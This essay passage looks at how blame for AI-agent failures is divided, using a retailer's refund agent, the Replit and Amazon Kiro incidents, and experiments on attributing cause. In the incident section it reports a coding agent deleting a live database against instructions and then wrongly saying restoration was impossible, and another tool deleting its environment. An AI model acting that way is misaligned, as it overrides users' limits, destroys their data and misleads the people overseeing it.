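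A company would probably be wrong to think it is safer to write nothing down. Monroy, a jury consultant, warns in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility* that jurors may treat an AI's unexpected conduct as foreseeable and as evidence of inadequate safeguards, and so advises companies to document their controls. Air Canada's missing documents also counted against it. The most damaging record identifies a danger and shows that nobody acted on it. Ben should therefore add what the retailer will do about the warehouse records, and by when.

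Inside the retailer, the most important part of the acknowledgment is its scope. If Ben's approval had lapsed before the bad refund, the investigator should ask who kept the agent running. If it was still valid and the losses were within his limit, he had accepted this kind of loss and had the authority to do so.

The customer who lied owes the $900. If the retailer cannot recover it from them, a contract may make the supplier pay for some faults in the agent. Otherwise the loss stays with the retailer, which chose to run the agent without the warehouse check.

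### The Replit and Amazon incidents

Two incidents at technology companies show how differently organisations can respond. In July 2025, the investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an AI coding agent from the software company Replit. He had instructed the agent to make no more changes without permission, but it deleted a live database with records of more than 1,200 executives. Lemkin then restored the data, despite a message from the agent that this was impossible.

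Lemkin publicly blamed the product. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, accepted this, calling the deletion unacceptable and saying it should never have been possible. Replit offered Lemkin a refund, began separating developers' test databases from the ones their customers use, and promised a mode in which the agent could discuss changes without making them. The agent had produced an apology saying it had "panicked", but this didn't help identify the cause, which was that an agent working on a draft could reach live data.

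In February 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that Amazon's coding tool Kiro had contributed to a 13-hour interruption of one of the company's cloud services the previous December, after the tool chose to delete and recreate the environment it was working on. Amazon called this "user error, not AI error", saying the engineer had broader permissions than expected. The company then introduced mandatory peer review for access to live systems. In March, the newspaper reported that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior colleague to approve AI-assisted changes. Amazon disputed the newspaper's account of how far AI was to blame for its outages.

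Even by Amazon's account, "user error" is an incomplete description. An engineer can misuse a permission only if somebody granted it, so whoever managed access is also responsible for the error. Amazon itself treated the problem as larger than one engineer when it changed the rules for others too.

Senior sign-off makes it easier to find out who approved a change, but it may not catch many more faults. In the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, even the advanced programmers fixed only 57% of the silent defects. If senior engineers receive AI-assisted changes faster than they can read them, they will be in Chloe's position. Replit's separation of databases looks like the stronger fix because it does not depend on a reviewer noticing anything.

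### How observers divide cause and blame

Colleagues, customers and jurors will also form their own views about who is responsible. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) ran five online experiments with people in the UK and the US. The first had 50 participants and the others about 160 each. Participants read about a person and an AI whose actions led to the hacking of bank accounts, then rated from 0 to 100 how much each caused the losses and how much each was to blame.

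| Situation | Person: cause | Person: blame | AI: cause | AI: blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person tells the AI to hack accounts | 82 | 87 | 62 | 47 |
| The person asks for money, and the AI chooses hacking | 51 | 50 | 80 | 74 |
| The AI chooses both the goal and the method | 48 | 49 | 78 | 73 |
| The AI tells the person to hack accounts | 84 | 87 | 56 | 57 |
| The AI asks for money, and the person chooses hacking | 93 | 94 | 27 | 26 |

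When both the person and the AI knowingly took part in the crime, people blamed the person more, whether the person gave the order or carried it out. When only one of them chose the crime, people mostly blamed the one who chose it. But a human who had only asked an AI for money still got a blame rating of 50, compared with 26 for an AI that had only asked a human for money. People seem to hold a person who gives an AI a task partly responsible for what happens as a result.

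The fourth experiment added the AI's developer, who had either ignored the results of security tests or never run them. People judged the developer about equally harshly in both cases. When the user had asked only for money, people saw the developer and the AI as causing the harm to a similar degree. Adding the developer lowered the ratings of the user but left those of the AI largely unchanged.

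The fifth experiment described the AI as two parts, a language model that planned the hack and a tool that carried it out. When the user had asked only for money, participants gave the user a blame rating of 28, compared with 50 from another group that read about a single AI. They gave the model 70 and the tool 79. The user did the same thing in both versions, and participants did not have to divide a fixed amount of blame. An investigator who lists every component of the refund system could therefore unintentionally make Ben look less responsible.

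That comparison is between people in separate experiments, so differences between the groups might explain some of the gap. The scenarios were also about serious crime, and none included an employer, a signed acknowledgment or someone like Chloe, who approves the harmful action and risks becoming a moral crumple zone. The experiments suggest that outsiders may readily blame the agent for the $900. California's law would stop the retailer from using that as a defence, but jurors might still blame the agent.

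People can blame an AI agent for harm without expecting it to put things right. *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2021) reports two experiments on bail decisions, each with 200 people. Participants blamed AI and human decision-makers to a similar degree and expected both to justify their decisions, but they assigned humans much more of the duty to do the task and oversee it.

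### Discipline and the willingness to report

If the retailer disciplines Chloe for the television refund, she may keep quiet about the next payment that looks wrong. Danish aviation offers some evidence for this worry. In 2001, Denmark introduced a confidential reporting system that protected air traffic controllers from punishment for most of the mistakes they reported. Naviair, which runs the country's air traffic control, received about 980 reports in the first year, compared with 15 the year before. The increase does not prove that flying became safer, and some of the reports probably concerned trivial events, but an organisation cannot fix problems it does not know about.

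The Danish scheme kept some individual consequences. It required controllers to report, and it did not protect gross negligence. These limits reflect roughly the best argument for consequences, which is that people who act carelessly or hide mistakes should not benefit from a rule meant for honest people. If nobody faces consequences, staff who check properly also have reason to resent those who don't, and managers can ignore warnings without being penalized. The UK's rules for senior managers in finance address that last problem.

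The retailer can satisfy much of both arguments by judging what people did rather than how much money it lost. Chloe should face no penalty, because she spent 65 seconds on a request that left out the one record she needed, the warehouse's. A penalty could be justified if she had been given that record and enough time, and had still approved everything within two seconds.

If Ben counted Chloe's requests but forgot to pause the agent as he had promised, the retailer might give the job to someone with more time. If he invented the counts, discipline is justified even if no money was lost, because false records keep others from finding the problem. If he asked for more reviewers and his manager refused, the manager should be held responsible for the workload.

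Organisations face a similar choice about what to disclose. In a complaint against OpenAI, the California Attorney General cites the company's admission that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and also accuses it of withholding details of the incidents. A company that notices only that the admission was used against OpenAI may disclose less. Regulators could reduce that incentive by lowering penalties for companies that disclose promptly and fully, without changing victims' compensation.

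The retailer can make the same distinction by protecting employees who report mistakes early, without limiting what customers can claim. It should also add the warehouse's records to the approval screen before it finishes deciding about Chloe and Ben, because the agent will send another 400 requests tomorrow.
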